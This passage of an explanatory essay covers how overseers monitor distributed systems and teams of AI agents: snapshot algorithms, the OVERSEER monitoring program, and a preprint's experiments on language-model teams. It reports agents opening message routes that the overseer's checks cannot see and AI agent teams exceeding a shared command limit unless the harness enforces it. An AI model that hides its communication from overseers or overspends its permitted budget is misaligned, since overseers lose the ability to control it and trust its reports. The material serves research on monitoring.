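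MISO's contingency analysis also listed several hundred problems at about 15:00, including some on FirstEnergy's system that nobody seems to have dealt with. It's unclear how reliable the list was, since the estimator behind it had no valid solution at the time. Even a reliable list that long would have been hard to use without a way to pick out the urgent items.

A working estimator would therefore have given MISO a better chance to intervene, without guaranteeing that it would. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) likewise attributes the blackout to what people and organisations did or failed to do, not to the alarm program or the trees. NERC wrote the industry's reliability standards, so it had an interest in blaming poor compliance more than weak standards. But the telephone transcripts support its conclusion, because they show that several organisations had parts of the right answer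 and did not act on them.

In September 2003, Midwest ISO (MISO) claimed that the transcripts would show it had followed NERC's guidelines on communication, but NERC later found otherwise. It identified seven violations, four by FirstEnergy and two by MISO, which had failed to notify other coordinators and had used out-of-date data to monitor the grid. The seventh was that MISO and PJM had no procedure for handling a danger that one of them saw in the other's area.

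### The rules that followed

In 2003 NERC had no authority to enforce its standards, and the Task Force's first recommendation was to make them mandatory, with substantial penalties. FERC's *Power Blackout*, a list of the federal energy regulator's responses, records that FERC set out a reliability policy on 14 April 2004, nine days after the final report. Congress provided the legal basis for enforceable standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC, which was reorganised as a corporation in 2006, became the body that sets and enforces the standards under FERC's supervision.

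Several of the Task Force's recommendations addressed the problems with MISO's estimator. It wanted companies to report unplanned outages to each other in near real time, for example within 15 minutes. NERC was already preparing a rule on regular updates to the shared database. The Task Force also endorsed NERC's order that regional councils test their models against how the grid actually behaved. And it asked FERC not to let new regional operators start work until their essential tools were functioning. On the day of the blackout, MISO still considered its estimator and contingency analysis to be under development.

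The Task Force proposed yearly independent tests of the main computer systems in control rooms, and large electronic maps of the grid fed by data that didn't pass through those systems. Such a map could have shown FirstEnergy's operators the failed lines while the alarms were frozen. The backup server was unable to do this because it took over the stalled program.

The recommendation on telephone calls was to set up standing emergency hotlines so that all the important parties could hear the same information. On the day of the blackout, AEP called FirstEnergy, MISO called PJM, and PJM called FirstEnergy, each with only part of the information. A hotline would probably have combined these parts sooner, though people on it could still have dismissed a correct report, as AEP did with its own.

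The Task Force also wanted legal protection for operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines. Without it, an operator who understood the danger might still hesitate, because the harm to those customers would be immediate and obvious, while nobody could prove that a blackout would otherwise have followed.

Some improvements came before the final report. According to FMLink's *Improved state estimator gives Midwest ISO comprehensive view of power grid* (2004), MISO began operating a new state estimator on 31 December 2003, covering the grid from Pennsylvania to Nebraska. FMLink's *New PJM state estimator provides big picture of the transmission grid* (2003) describes a PJM estimator that reached from Minnesota to the Atlantic. Both estimators covered Ohio, so each coordinator could model lines on the other's side of the boundary.

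Utilities also needed a way to combine their data without each building an enormous model. PSERC (2003), published two months before the blackout, studies this problem and describes work on a distributed estimator for exchanging data between utilities.

*Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004) records that the two governments extended the Task Force's mandate by a year to see that its recommendations were carried out. The governments had reason to do so, because the investigators had found that parts of the industry had never properly applied the lessons of earlier blackouts.

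Investigators had to work through thousands of data items to establish the order of events, which was slow partly because many of the grid's recorders didn't keep the same time. The Task Force recommended recorders that set their clocks by GPS. Control rooms also face a timing problem during events because their computers may take from a few seconds to several minutes to collect one round of readings. Even accurate readings from the same round can therefore describe the grid at different moments.

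## Distributed snapshots: combining reports made at different moments

Suppose a bank has 100 euros in a Paris account and 50 in a Rome account, and Paris transfers 30 euros to Rome. Head office, the overseer in this example, asks each branch for its balance. If Paris answers before sending the money and Rome answers after receiving it, head office adds 100 and 80 and gets 180. If Paris answers after sending the money and Rome answers before receiving it, head office adds 70 and 50 and gets 120. Every answer is accurate, but the bank has 150 euros throughout, counting any money in transit.

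Asking both branches at the same instant wouldn't fully solve this, because their computers' clocks don't agree exactly and even simultaneous answers leave out money in transit. A more practical approach is to use the messages that pass between the branches, instead of the time of day, to work out which answers can belong together.

### Ordering events without a shared clock

In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a relation called *happened before*. An event is anything an agent does, including sending or receiving a message. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a → b*, in any of these cases:

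- The same agent did both, and did *a* first.
- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its receipt.
- *a* happened before some event *c*, and *c* happened before *b*.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. They need not be simultaneous. If Paris hires a cashier on Monday and Rome hires one on Thursday, the hires are concurrent as long as no chain of messages leads from one to the other.

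*Vector clocks*, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern introduced independently in the late 1980s, express this relation in numbers. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the list to every message it sends. When an agent receives a message, it raises any lower counters in its list to match the message's, then adds one to its own counter for the receipt. Event *a* happened before event *b* exactly when none of *a*'s counters is higher than *b*'s and at least one is lower.

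Both branches' clocks start at (0, 0), with the Paris counter first. Sending the 30 euros moves the Paris clock to (1, 0), and receiving them moves the Rome clock to (1, 1).

A *snapshot* is a set of reports, one from each agent. It is *consistent* if every message recorded as received in one report is recorded as sent in the sender's report. To test this, head office checks that Rome's report doesn't count more events in Paris than Paris's own report does, and vice versa.

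| Paris reports | Rome reports | Sum of balances | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, clock (0, 0) | 50, clock (0, 0) | 150 | Consistent, before the transfer |
| 70, clock (1, 0) | 50, clock (0, 0) | 120 | Consistent, with 30 in transit |
| 70, clock (1, 0) | 80, clock (1, 1) | 150 | Consistent, after the transfer |
| 100, clock (0, 0) | 80, clock (1, 1) | 180 | Inconsistent |

The two wrong totals therefore have different causes. The balances that add up to 120 are consistent with each other, and head office only has to add the money in transit. The balances that add up to 180 are inconsistent, because Rome's report counts one event in Paris while Paris's own report counts none.

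An inconsistent snapshot can still have balances that add up to 150, so checking the sum can't replace this test. Suppose Rome receives the 30 euros and immediately sends 30 back. Its balance is 50 again, with the clock at (1, 2). If head office combines this with Paris's opening report of 100, the sum is 150, but adding the 30 euros on their way back to Paris would bring the total to 180.

### The marker algorithm

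Vector clocks let head office test reports it already has. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives a procedure for agents to produce a consistent snapshot, including messages in transit, without interrupting their work. Lamport considers the procedure a straightforward application of his earlier ideas.

The algorithm assumes that channels neither lose nor corrupt messages, that they deliver messages in the order sent, and that every message arrives eventually. The agents share no clock and no memory. Any agent can start the snapshot, provided that messages from it can reach all the others, directly or through other agents. The agents use a special message called a *marker* and follow three rules:

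- An agent that records its own state sends a marker along each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
- An agent that receives a marker and hasn't yet recorded its state does so at once. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty.
- An agent that receives a marker after recording its state looks at what arrived on that channel in between. It records those messages as the ones in transit.

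Suppose Rome starts a snapshot while the 30 euros are on their way:

1. Paris has sent the money and holds 70.
2. Rome records its balance of 50, sends a marker to Paris and starts noting what arrives from there.
3. The 30 euros arrive. Rome now holds 80 and notes the 30.
4. Rome's marker reaches Paris, which records its balance of 70, records the channel from Rome as empty, and sends a marker back.
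5. The marker from Paris reaches Rome, which stops noting and records 30 euros in transit.

The snapshot records 70 in Paris, 50 in Rome and 30 in transit, a total of 150. The branches still have to send these figures to head office.

If Paris starts the snapshot before the transfer, it records 100, sends its marker and then sends the money. The marker arrives first, so Rome records 50 before the money comes in. This requires the channel to deliver messages in the order they were sent. If the money could overtake the marker, Rome would record 80 and the total would be 180 again.

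A snapshot made this way can show a state that never existed. Suppose Paris records 100, sends its marker and then sends the 30 euros. Rome then sends 10 euros to Paris before the marker arrives. When it does, Rome records 40 and sends its own marker, which reaches Paris after the 10 euros, so Paris records the 10 euros as in transit. The snapshot adds up to 150, with 100 in Paris, 40 in Rome and 10 on the way. But Paris had already sent its 30 euros when Rome sent its 10, so the bank was never in this state.

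Chandy and Lamport prove that the recorded state is nevertheless a possible one. The bank could have passed through it on the way from its actual state when the snapshot began to its actual state when the snapshot ended. Their proof reorders the events. Paris sent its money after recording its balance, and Rome sent its money before recording. Neither transfer depended on the other, so swapping them leaves the sequence of events at each branch unchanged.

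The same exchange works in general. Suppose one agent acts after recording its state, and in the next event another agent acts before recording. The second event can't be the receipt of a message sent in the first, because the first agent's marker would have arrived before the message and made the second agent record. The two events can therefore change places. Repeating this puts everything that agents did before recording ahead of everything they did afterwards, and the state between the two groups is the one in the snapshot.

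A snapshot is enough to detect *stable* conditions, which stay true once they become true. Examples are a deadlock, in which agents wait for each other forever, and termination, in which all the agents have finished and no message in transit can restart one. Asking each agent whether it has finished would miss such a message. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the deadlock still exists when the snapshot algorithm ends. If it shows none, there was none when the algorithm began, but one may have formed since. A balance isn't stable, so anyone who acts on a recorded balance risks a stale read, a decision based on a value that has changed.

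### Routes that the clocks don't record

Now suppose a customer withdraws 30 euros in cash in Paris, takes the train to Rome and deposits the money there. Each branch counts its own event, but no message carries the Paris counter to Rome, so Rome's clock after the deposit is (0, 1). If head office combines Paris's report from before the withdrawal with Rome's report from after the deposit, it has a balance of 100 euros with clock (0, 0) and a balance of 80 euros with clock (0, 1). The snapshot passes the test, although its total of 180 euros counts the 30 euros twice.

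Markers fail in the same way if the customer arrives before the marker. Paris records 100 and sends its marker, the customer takes the cash to Rome by train, and Rome records 80 when the marker arrives. The algorithm keeps later messages behind the marker, but it doesn't control when the customer arrives.

Lamport's 1978 paper describes this problem. In its example, a person makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who makes another request on a different computer. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. To prevent this, the caller can tell the friend the first request's timestamp, so that the friend can give the second request a later one. Alternatively, the system can keep the computers' physical clocks synchronized so closely that they differ by less than the time any outside message takes to arrive.

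Agents can create such a route without telling anyone, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board in 2026. A shared file or database is also a route, since one agent can read it to find out what another has done. In the bank's case, the impossible total would reveal the problem, but most tasks have no total that must stay the same. In those tasks, the overseer's snapshot passes every check, and nothing shows that a route is missing.

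### Conditions that possibly or definitely held

One snapshot can easily miss a condition that lasted only a moment. Robert Cooper and Keith Marzullo, in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (1991), therefore considered every order of events that the messages allow. A condition *possibly* held if it was true at some point in at least one of these orders, and *definitely* held if it was true at some point in every one.

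Suppose again that Paris sends 30 euros and Rome sends 10, each before receiving the other's money. The messages allow four orders:

| Order of events | Balances in Paris and Rome, from start to finish |
|---|---|
| Paris sends, Rome sends, Paris receives, Rome receives | 100/50, 70/50, 70/40, 80/40, 80/70 |
| Paris sends, Rome sends, Rome receives, Paris receives | 100/50, 70/50, 70/40, 70/70, 80/70 |
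| Rome sends, Paris sends, Paris receives, Rome receives | 100/50, 100/40, 70/40, 80/40, 80/70 |
| Rome sends, Paris sends, Rome receives, Paris receives | 100/50, 100/40, 70/40, 70/70, 80/70 |

The two accounts possibly held equal amounts, because 70/70 appears in two of the orders. Both transfers were definitely in transit at once, because all four orders pass through 70/40. A condition can definitely hold even if different states satisfy it in different orders. For example, exactly one transfer between Paris and Rome was definitely in transit after the first event, but it may have been either one.

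The appropriate standard depends on the harm a mistake would do. If equal balances would be dangerous, head office should investigate whenever they possibly occurred. If it needs proof that both transfers were once in transit together, it should use the "definitely" standard. A consistent snapshot that shows a condition establishes only that the condition possibly held.

In the ordering-service example, one agent reports Tuesday's data at 9:00, the database is restored to Monday's backup at 9:05, and another agent reports installing version 5 at 9:10. If the agents exchange no messages, their reports pass the consistency test, because no message shows that the restore came before the installation. On that evidence, version 5 possibly ran on Tuesday's data. Reliable clocks would rule this out by showing the order of the two events.

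The computation needed to examine every order grows quickly. Ten agents with ten events each can have up to 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, combined states. Messages between the agents rule out some of these states, so an overseer has the most to consider when agents rarely communicate.

### What all the agents can know together

A snapshot gives the overseer a combined picture, but the agents don't learn from it what the others know. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define several levels of group knowledge. A group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know it, as with the village leaders in HiddenBench. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. To detect a deadlock, one agent only needs to learn what the group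 already knows between them, but agents need common knowledge to act at exactly the same time.

Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two generals who will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a plan to attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that it arrived. General B sends a confirmation, but now B needs to know that the confirmation arrived. Every further confirmation creates the same problem for whoever sent it.

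No exchange of messages can guarantee that two generals attack together if any message might be lost. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of delivered messages. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if it doesn't arrive, so that message is unnecessary. The same reasoning removes each earlier message until none are left. But the generals had no plan to attack without any messages, so no plan can give the guarantee.

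The general theorem is that, when any message may be lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have become so without any messages. For example, if both generals can see the same perfectly accurate clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge, without any message, that it is five o'clock.

Reliable delivery isn't enough for common knowledge if the delay is uncertain. Suppose a message takes either no time or one second to arrive, and doesn't state when it was sent. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver doesn't know when that second began, so it must wait a second after the message arrives to be sure that the sender knows. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second, so they never reach common knowledge. If they shared a clock and the message stated its sending time, they would have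 common knowledge one second after that time. Halpern and Moses argue that practical systems always have some uncertainty about timing, so strictly speaking they can't gain common knowledge.

Most tasks need only a weaker form of common knowledge. If a broadcast reaches every agent within the same two seconds, the agents can act within two seconds of each other. If messages are certain to arrive but may take any length of time, each agent can rely on the others to act eventually. Agents can also agree to act when their own clocks reach a certain time, and their actions will then be as close together in time as their clocks are. Halpern and Moses think this last form, *timestamped* common knowledge, often matches what system designers need.

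Over unreliable channels, however, the generals cannot guarantee even an eventual response. They can only make failure unlikely. Suppose the enemy has a one in ten chance of capturing each messenger, independently of the others. General A sends five messengers and attacks at dawn without waiting for an answer, and General B attacks if at least one arrives. The chance that A attacks alone is one in 100,000. If all five take the same road and one patrol can capture them all, sending five may be little safer than sending one.

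The impossibility result also troubled economists and game theorists, who often rely on common knowledge in their analyses. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a revised definition that lets such analyses work in changing situations where traditional common knowledge doesn't arise.

### OVERSEER: inferring what a team is doing

Clocks and markers work only if someone can change how the agents communicate. An overseer who can't do that may still be able to listen to the messages the agents already send. *Monitoring Deployed Agent Teams* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) describes OVERSEER, a program that infers a team's state from such messages.

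OVERSEER was tested on 11 agents, programs that carried out a simulated evacuation of civilians. Eight flew helicopters, and the others planned routes, looked up threats and took commands from a person. Four research groups had built the agents, which ran on computers in different places. Before OVERSEER, checking on a run sometimes took a series of frantic phone calls between operators in different states.

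If every agent had reported its state regularly, a 15-minute run would have taken about 50,000 messages. Reporting only changes would have taken about 2,000. The agents normally exchanged about 100, or one for every 20 changes of state. OVERSEER had to work out the other changes from a list of the team's plans and their possible order, a chart of which agents belonged to which subteam, and the average length of each plan.

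The simplest method in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) estimates each agent's plan separately. When an agent announces a plan, the program updates its estimate for that agent. Between messages, it gradually shifts probability to the plans that could come next. If a plan lasts *d* units of time on average, the program assumes a probability of *1 − e^(−1/d)* that it will end in the next unit, however long it has already lasted. For a plan that averages 60 units, this is about 1.7%. The paper reports that this method was right less than 4% of the time, because some agents rarely sent messages and the plans varied greatly in length.

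OVERSEER relies on the assumption, called *coherence*, that teammates usually carry out their shared plan together. If one transport helicopter announces that it has started picking people up, the program infers that the other transport helicopters have too, and that the escorts have begun escorting them. A single message can therefore update the estimate for the whole team. The program also saves memory by keeping one set of 66 plans for all 11 agents instead of a separate set for each, which would total 726 plans.

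Teams also communicate at predictable points. If some agent always announces the end of a flight before the landing begins, silence suggests that the team is still flying. OVERSEER learned these habits by recording which plans the agents announced in an earlier run.

Coherence alone raised accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points. OVERSEER identified the correct state in 84% of checks on average when it combined coherence with the expected messages and the plan lengths. Its accuracy ranged from 72% to 97% across ten runs, with 22 to 45 checks in each.

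In three of these runs, the researchers compared OVERSEER with people who read the same messages. Five beginners averaged no more than 70% even in their best run. The one expert, Kaminka himself, did better than OVERSEER in one run and worse in the other two. He already knew the test runs, which probably gave him an advantage. But one expert and three runs are too few to show how OVERSEER compares with experts in general.

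The assumption that makes OVERSEER accurate also limits what it can recognise. It can't represent a state in which one helicopter has begun landing while a teammate, which should be landing too, is still following the flight plan. It can often still detect that something is wrong, because a message doesn't fit any state it allows. Kaminka and colleagues also assume that the agents tell each other the truth and don't try to avoid being overheard.

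Crashed and unresponsive agents also caused problems. In two runs with more failures than usual, the predictions about messages worked less well than the estimates of how long plans last. OVERSEER had learned from successful runs, but the agents were now sending messages about the failures instead of their usual ones.

Relying on silence is also risky when messages can go missing. The researchers hid a random tenth of the messages from OVERSEER and lowered the probability it assigned to receiving each predicted message from 100% to 90%. Accuracy fell by less than 8% in two runs and by slightly more than 10% in a third. They did not test a channel that had stopped completely, as the alarms had in 2003 while FirstEnergy's operators were waiting for them.

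## Agent reports that agree in pairs but not as a whole

OVERSEER could often infer what silent agents were doing, but inference isn't always enough. If two situations produce exactly the same reports but need different actions, no overseer can be sure of acting correctly in both. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a preprint about teams of AI agents, proves this. It also examines a different failure, in which any two reports are consistent with each other but no possible situation fits all of them.

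### Situations that look the same

Suppose the overseer of the ordering service learns that the database has been restored from its latest backup and that version 5 is installed. The overseer should open the shop if that backup is Tuesday's, but should load Tuesday's data first if it is Monday's. Both situations produce the same two reports, so the overseer does the same thing in both and is wrong in one of them.

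Heng's theorem gives the exact condition for avoiding this. An action is *valid* if the rules of the task allow it in the actual situation, and a *policy* picks one action for each possible observation. If *C(x)* is the set of valid actions in situation *x*, a policy can guarantee a valid action exactly when, for every observation *y*,

*⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, over all situations x that produce y*

In words, all the situations that look the same must have at least one valid action in common.

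A policy can always act validly exactly when, for each observation, some action is valid in every situation that produces that observation. If a policy always acts validly, the single action it picks for an observation must be valid in all of those situations. Conversely, if each observation has such an action, a policy that picks it always acts validly.

The problem arises if any delay counts as a failure. If the overseer may keep the shop closed and ask for the backup's date, that action is valid in both situations and the problem disappears. This result therefore doesn't apply to an overseer who can always pause, though such an overseer may get nothing done.

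Guessing helps only a little. Suppose *k* situations look the same to the overseer and no action is valid in more than one of them. The overseer can't tell the situations apart, so it chooses each action with the same probability in all of them. Each action succeeds in at most one situation, so the *k* chances of success add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is 1/*k* or lower. The overseer can achieve a 1/*k* chance in every situation by taking one valid action for each and choosing among them with equal probability.

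The limit applies to the worst case. If the latest backup is up to date 90% of the time, an overseer who always opens the shop is right that often, but is wrong every time the backup is old. Guessing also works better when the valid actions overlap across situations. Suppose actions *a* and *b* are valid in one situation, *b* and *c* in another, and *a* and *c* in a third. Any fixed choice fails in one situation, but a random choice among the three actions succeeds two times in three in every situation.

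Extra information raises the limit by splitting the situations into smaller groups. With *b* yes-or-no answers, the worst-case chance is at most 1/⌈*k*/2ᵇ⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For four situations, one answer can raise the limit from 1/4 to 1/2, and two can remove the uncertainty. More reasoning doesn't raise the limit, and neither does discussion if no agent has observed anything that differs between the situations. Discussion can help with a hidden profile, because some agent holds each missing fact.

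The theorem comes close to restating what it means for situations to look the same, and Heng acknowledges that the underlying idea has classical precedents. In practice, it can be used to test reports. A report format is sufficient if it never merges two situations that allow different actions. For example, if a team has a budget of 20 commands and its report records only whether any are left, the overseer can't judge a request to run five more, because there may be ten left or only one.

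Finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is *NP-hard*, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Finding a small sufficient set, though not necessarily the smallest, is easier. A program looks for two situations that look the same in the current report but that the rules treat differently, adds a fact that separates them, and repeats until it finds no more such pairs. Heng tried this on 200 simulated purchasing projects whose rules changed two or three times. The method allowed no invalid purchases and cost 28% as much as reporting every available fact.

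In the same simulation, every rule change made another fact necessary, so keeping the original set of facts caused errors. Using the old facts with the old rules allowed 3,961 invalid actions, while updating the rules without adding facts blocked 2,618 valid ones. In 50 projects, none of the available facts recorded the start of a purchasing freeze, and the method correctly reported the matter as unresolved. However, the simulation used no language models, and the program could list every possible situation in advance, which an overseer of a real task usually can't.

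### A test with one hidden event

Heng tested the limit on gpt-6-sol, the language model used in all the preprint's agent experiments. Each of 40 tasks contained a log of 60 events in which three teams changed a shared setting, undid changes or reapplied them. The model had to name the current version. The last event was one of three operations, each leaving a different version in place. Heng ran every task twice, once with that event visible and once with it blacked out.

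| What the model had to work with | Event visible | Event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A search tool that couldn't show the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A search tool that could show it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

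Guessing among three versions would give about 13 correct answers on average, and 17 or more about one time in seven. The model's stated confidence also fell from 100% to between 35% and 45%, which seems to reflect that it was guessing.

Hiding the event made the three possible tasks identical, so no model could reliably beat one in three. The low scores therefore reveal little about gpt-6-sol. The perfect scores show that it could follow a long log and that a single missing fact accounted for the whole drop.

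In a companion preprint, Heng repeated the test with 80 new tasks on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both solved all 80 when told the current version. Without that fact, Opus solved 13 to 21 and Haiku 0 to 6, depending on the set-up, while guessing among the three versions would solve about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version from before the hidden event, which was always wrong because each of the three operations changed the version. Haiku treated a missing record as evidence that nothing had happened, much as FirstEnergy's operators did when their alarms went silent.

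### Three reports that fit only in pairs

In Heng's other kind of failure, the overseer may have all the facts the agents can offer. Suppose the database, the ordering software and the order form can each use either an old or a new data format. Call their formats *x*, *y* and *z*. Three agents each report on two of them:

- *x* = *y*: the database and the software use the same format.
- *y* = *z*: the software and the form use the same format.
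- *x* ≠ *z*: the database and the form use different formats.

Any two of these reports can be true together. If all three parts use the old format, *x* = *y* and *y* = *z* both hold. If only the form uses the new format, *x* = *y* and *x* ≠ *z* hold. If only the database uses the old format, *y* = *z* and *x* ≠ *z* hold. But *x* = *y* and *y* = *z* imply *x* = *z*, so the three reports can't all be true.

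Comparing the reports two at a time doesn't reveal this. The reports *x* = *y* and *y* = *z* share only the software's format, and each allows that format to be old or new. The same goes for the other two pairs.

The conflict would appear if the agents named the actual formats. The agent that reports different formats for the database and the form would contradict one of the other two agents about one of those formats, or those two would contradict each other about the software's format. Heng points out that agents usually exchange constraints, plans and ranges instead of settled values. An overseer can reduce the risk by asking for values wherever the agents know them.

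### Why loops are harder than trees

The shape of the overlaps determines whether pairwise checks are enough. The three format reports form a loop because each pair shares a fact. If the third agent reported on the form and the web page instead, the reports would form a chain, which is a simple kind of tree. In 1983, the database researchers Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved that pairwise agreement guarantees overall agreement when the overlaps form a tree. When the overlaps contain a loop, some sets of reports agree in pairs but conflict as a whole.

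To see why trees are safe, suppose that every two reports allow the same values for the facts they share. The overseer first chooses values that one report allows. A neighbouring report must also allow the values chosen for the shared facts, so the overseer can fill in that report's remaining facts and move on. In a tree, each new report connects to the part already filled in at only one place, so the overseer can always find values that fit.

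In a loop, the last report connects two values that are already set. If the overseer sets the database's format, *x*, to old, then *x* = *y* makes the software's format old, and *y* = *z* makes the form's format old. The last report, *x* ≠ *z*, allows either *x* or *z* to be old, but not both. Not every loop contains such a conflict, but pairwise checks can no longer rule one out.

An orchestrator can turn a loop into a tree by keeping one record of all the shared facts. If it tries to list formats for the database, the software and the form, it finds that no combination satisfies all three agents. The orchestrator needs the facts themselves to find this conflict, because a note that each agent has checked its work with its neighbours would not reveal it.

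Checking larger groups of reports can still miss a conflict. Suppose ten agents are arranged in a ring. Nine report that their format matches the next agent's, and the tenth reports that its format differs from the first's. Any nine of these reports can be true together, but not all ten. A check on groups of any fixed size will miss this kind of conflict if the ring is long enough. An overseer can still find it quickly by following the reports around the ring once.

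For some kinds of reports, agreement between every pair of agents guarantees agreement among all of them. Suppose each agent reports a single unbroken period when it is free. If every two agents have some time in common, then there is a time when all of them are free, however many agents there are.

### Conversions that don't return to the start

Heng's numerical example involves a beam whose length three agents record in different units. The design agent uses metres, the fabrication agent millimetres and the cost agent inches. The correct length is 1 metre, and the agents convert it as follows:

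1. From metres to millimetres: 1 × 1000 = 1000.
2. From millimetres to inches: 1000 ÷ 25 = 40. The divisor should be 25.4.
3. From inches back to metres: 40 × 0.0254 = 1.016.

Each conversion looks plausible, but together they add 16 millimetres to the beam's measurement. Heng uses a known mathematical result to show that reversible conversions can all describe one object if and only if every loop of conversions returns the value it started with.

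Here, a table of units would expose the wrong divisor without a loop check. The check is more useful when agents have nothing to look up, such as when they match customer records between companies. Like the test on the substation's meters, it can detect an error without locating it, and it can miss an error that two conversions share. If the cost agent multiplied by 0.025, the length would come back as exactly 1 metre, but the record in inches would still be 40 instead of 39.37.

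The overseer can avoid following every loop by picking enough conversions to connect all the agents in a tree, using them to work out what each agent's figures should be, and then testing the remaining conversions. For *V* connected agents and *E* conversions, this takes *E − V* + 1 tests. Three agents in a triangle need one test, and ten agents with a conversion between every pair need 36. In a simulation, this method found all 600 planted errors, while checking only loops of up to six conversions found about two-thirds of them.

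Real data contain similar loops. In a yearly competition, programs match the terms of seven vocabularies that describe academic conferences. Heng looked for chains of matches that equated two different terms in the same vocabulary, even though each pair of vocabularies seemed to match one-to-one. Such chains appeared in 23 of 45 sets of matches from 2018 to 2024. In 2025, five programs' matches implied that "author" and "author of paper" in one vocabulary meant the same thing.

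These chains suggest errors but don't prove them, since two names in a vocabulary may occasionally mean the same thing. In the 2025 data, 41.7% of the matches on such chains were missing from the experts' reference list, compared with 27.0% of other matches. The list is incomplete, so neither figure is an error rate.

Heng then gave gpt-6-sol 40 groups of matches, each containing a conflict of this kind, and asked it to decide which matches to keep. An agent that saw a whole group resolved the conflict every time. When separate agents each saw only the matches between two vocabularies, conflicts remained in 9 of the 40 merged results. A check on the whole network found all nine, but pairwise checks found none. Heng chose the groups because they contained conflicts, so 9 in 40 is not an estimate of how often ordinary merges go wrong.

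Repairing the conflicts was harder than finding them. The program reported each conflict to every agent involved, and each agent dropped its own match. This removed 47 matches, although one well-chosen removal per conflict would have been enough. The F1 score, which combines the share of kept matches that were right with the share of right matches that were kept, fell from 0.796 to 0.774. Heng also shows that finding the smallest repair can be NP-hard even when detecting the conflict is quick.

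### A common limit needs an owner

Agents can overspend a shared budget even when their reports don't overlap. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10 and nobody has spent anything. Each agent checks its own spending and correctly finds that it may spend 6, but together they spend 12. Comparing their separate checks can't prevent this unless someone adds up the spending.

Heng tested how language-model agents behave under a shared limit, using a task from *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests in which the operating system enforces each agent's role. A planner, an executor and a verifier work together. Reading the full requirements, changing the files and approving the result are separate permissions, and no single role has all three. Heng's version allowed the team 20 commands in total. In some runs the *harness* also enforced this limit. The harness is the code around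 a language model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and decides which take effect.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57–72 |
| Team that could see the live count | 4 of 5 | 29 in the median run |
| Harness refused any command after the 20th | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |
| Harness gave the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6 | 0 of 5 | No more than 20 |

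The zeros follow from the design, since a program that refuses the 21st command makes it impossible to exceed the limit. The experiment tested whether a visible count would be enough and whether a hard limit would stop the team from getting its work done. The count cut the number of commands used by more than half but rarely kept a team within the limit. In a separate set of five runs with a live counter, four also went over the limit.

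Average progress on the task was 0.874 out of 1 with the limit enforced and 0.860 without it. Five runs are too few to rule out that the limit reduces progress modestly, but a large reduction looks unlikely. Fixed quotas scored higher, at 0.960, though Heng had relaxed the rules for approving the result in those runs. With quotas, one agent also can't use what another has left over, a drawback that a single task may not reveal.

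I think the live-count result shows that the teams lacked somebody with the duty and the power to refuse, which matters even when every agent knows the total. Heng draws a slightly different conclusion from it, that independent checks can't protect a common budget. But agents that see an accurate total are no longer checking only their own spending. If they act in turn, they have all the information they need to stop at 20, yet they kept going. A single agent given the same task stayed within the limit in all five runs, which is consistent with this, but Heng uses that arrangement only as a reference because it differed from the teams in other ways.

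Whoever owns a limit also has to count the right thing. In an earlier set of 27 runs, Heng's guard made no difference because it counted entries in a ledger inside the task rather than commands. Teams ran 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20.

Agents can also exhaust a shared resource because they are competing for it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a test in which each agent earned a reward for what it took from a shared pool, so an agent that expected the others to take more had a reason to take some first. The TeamBench agents had no such incentive, so their overspending is harder to explain as self-interest.

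### Changes that come undone

A report can also stop being true after the overseer has accepted it. Heng studied this with τ²-bench Telecom, a test in which an AI assistant helps a simulated customer fix a phone problem. The assistant changes settings at the phone company, and the customer changes settings on the phone. In three tasks, Heng's program silently undid a change that the assistant had completed.

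The assistant made 15 attempts at these tasks under each arrangement. On the test's own scale, it scored 0.00 without extra checks, 0.07 (one success in 15) with ordinary policy checks, and 1.00 with Heng's harness. The ordinary checks examined a change when the assistant tried to make it, so they did not run again after it succeeded. The harness kept monitoring the completed change and sent the assistant one notice when it disappeared. The assistant then made the change again every time.

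The gap is large, but it is between an assistant that learned of the problem and one that usually didn't. Heng concedes that any ordinary program that monitored completed changes would do as well as the harness. Heng also inserted the failures, so the scores don't measure how often such failures occur in practice.

In two other tasks, Heng's program set up a stale read by changing a figure after the assistant had looked it up. The ordinary checks let the outdated action through in all ten attempts, while the harness used version checks to stop it every time. The test's own grading did not detect the outdated actions and gave the ordinary arrangement full marks.

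In the other seven altered tasks, the inserted change broke a rule that the ordinary checks already covered, so Heng predicted before the runs that these checks would do just as well. Both arrangements prevented every violation and scored 0.86. Two of the seven tasks were poor tests of the prediction because the assistant noticed the change by itself and made no mistake even without checks.

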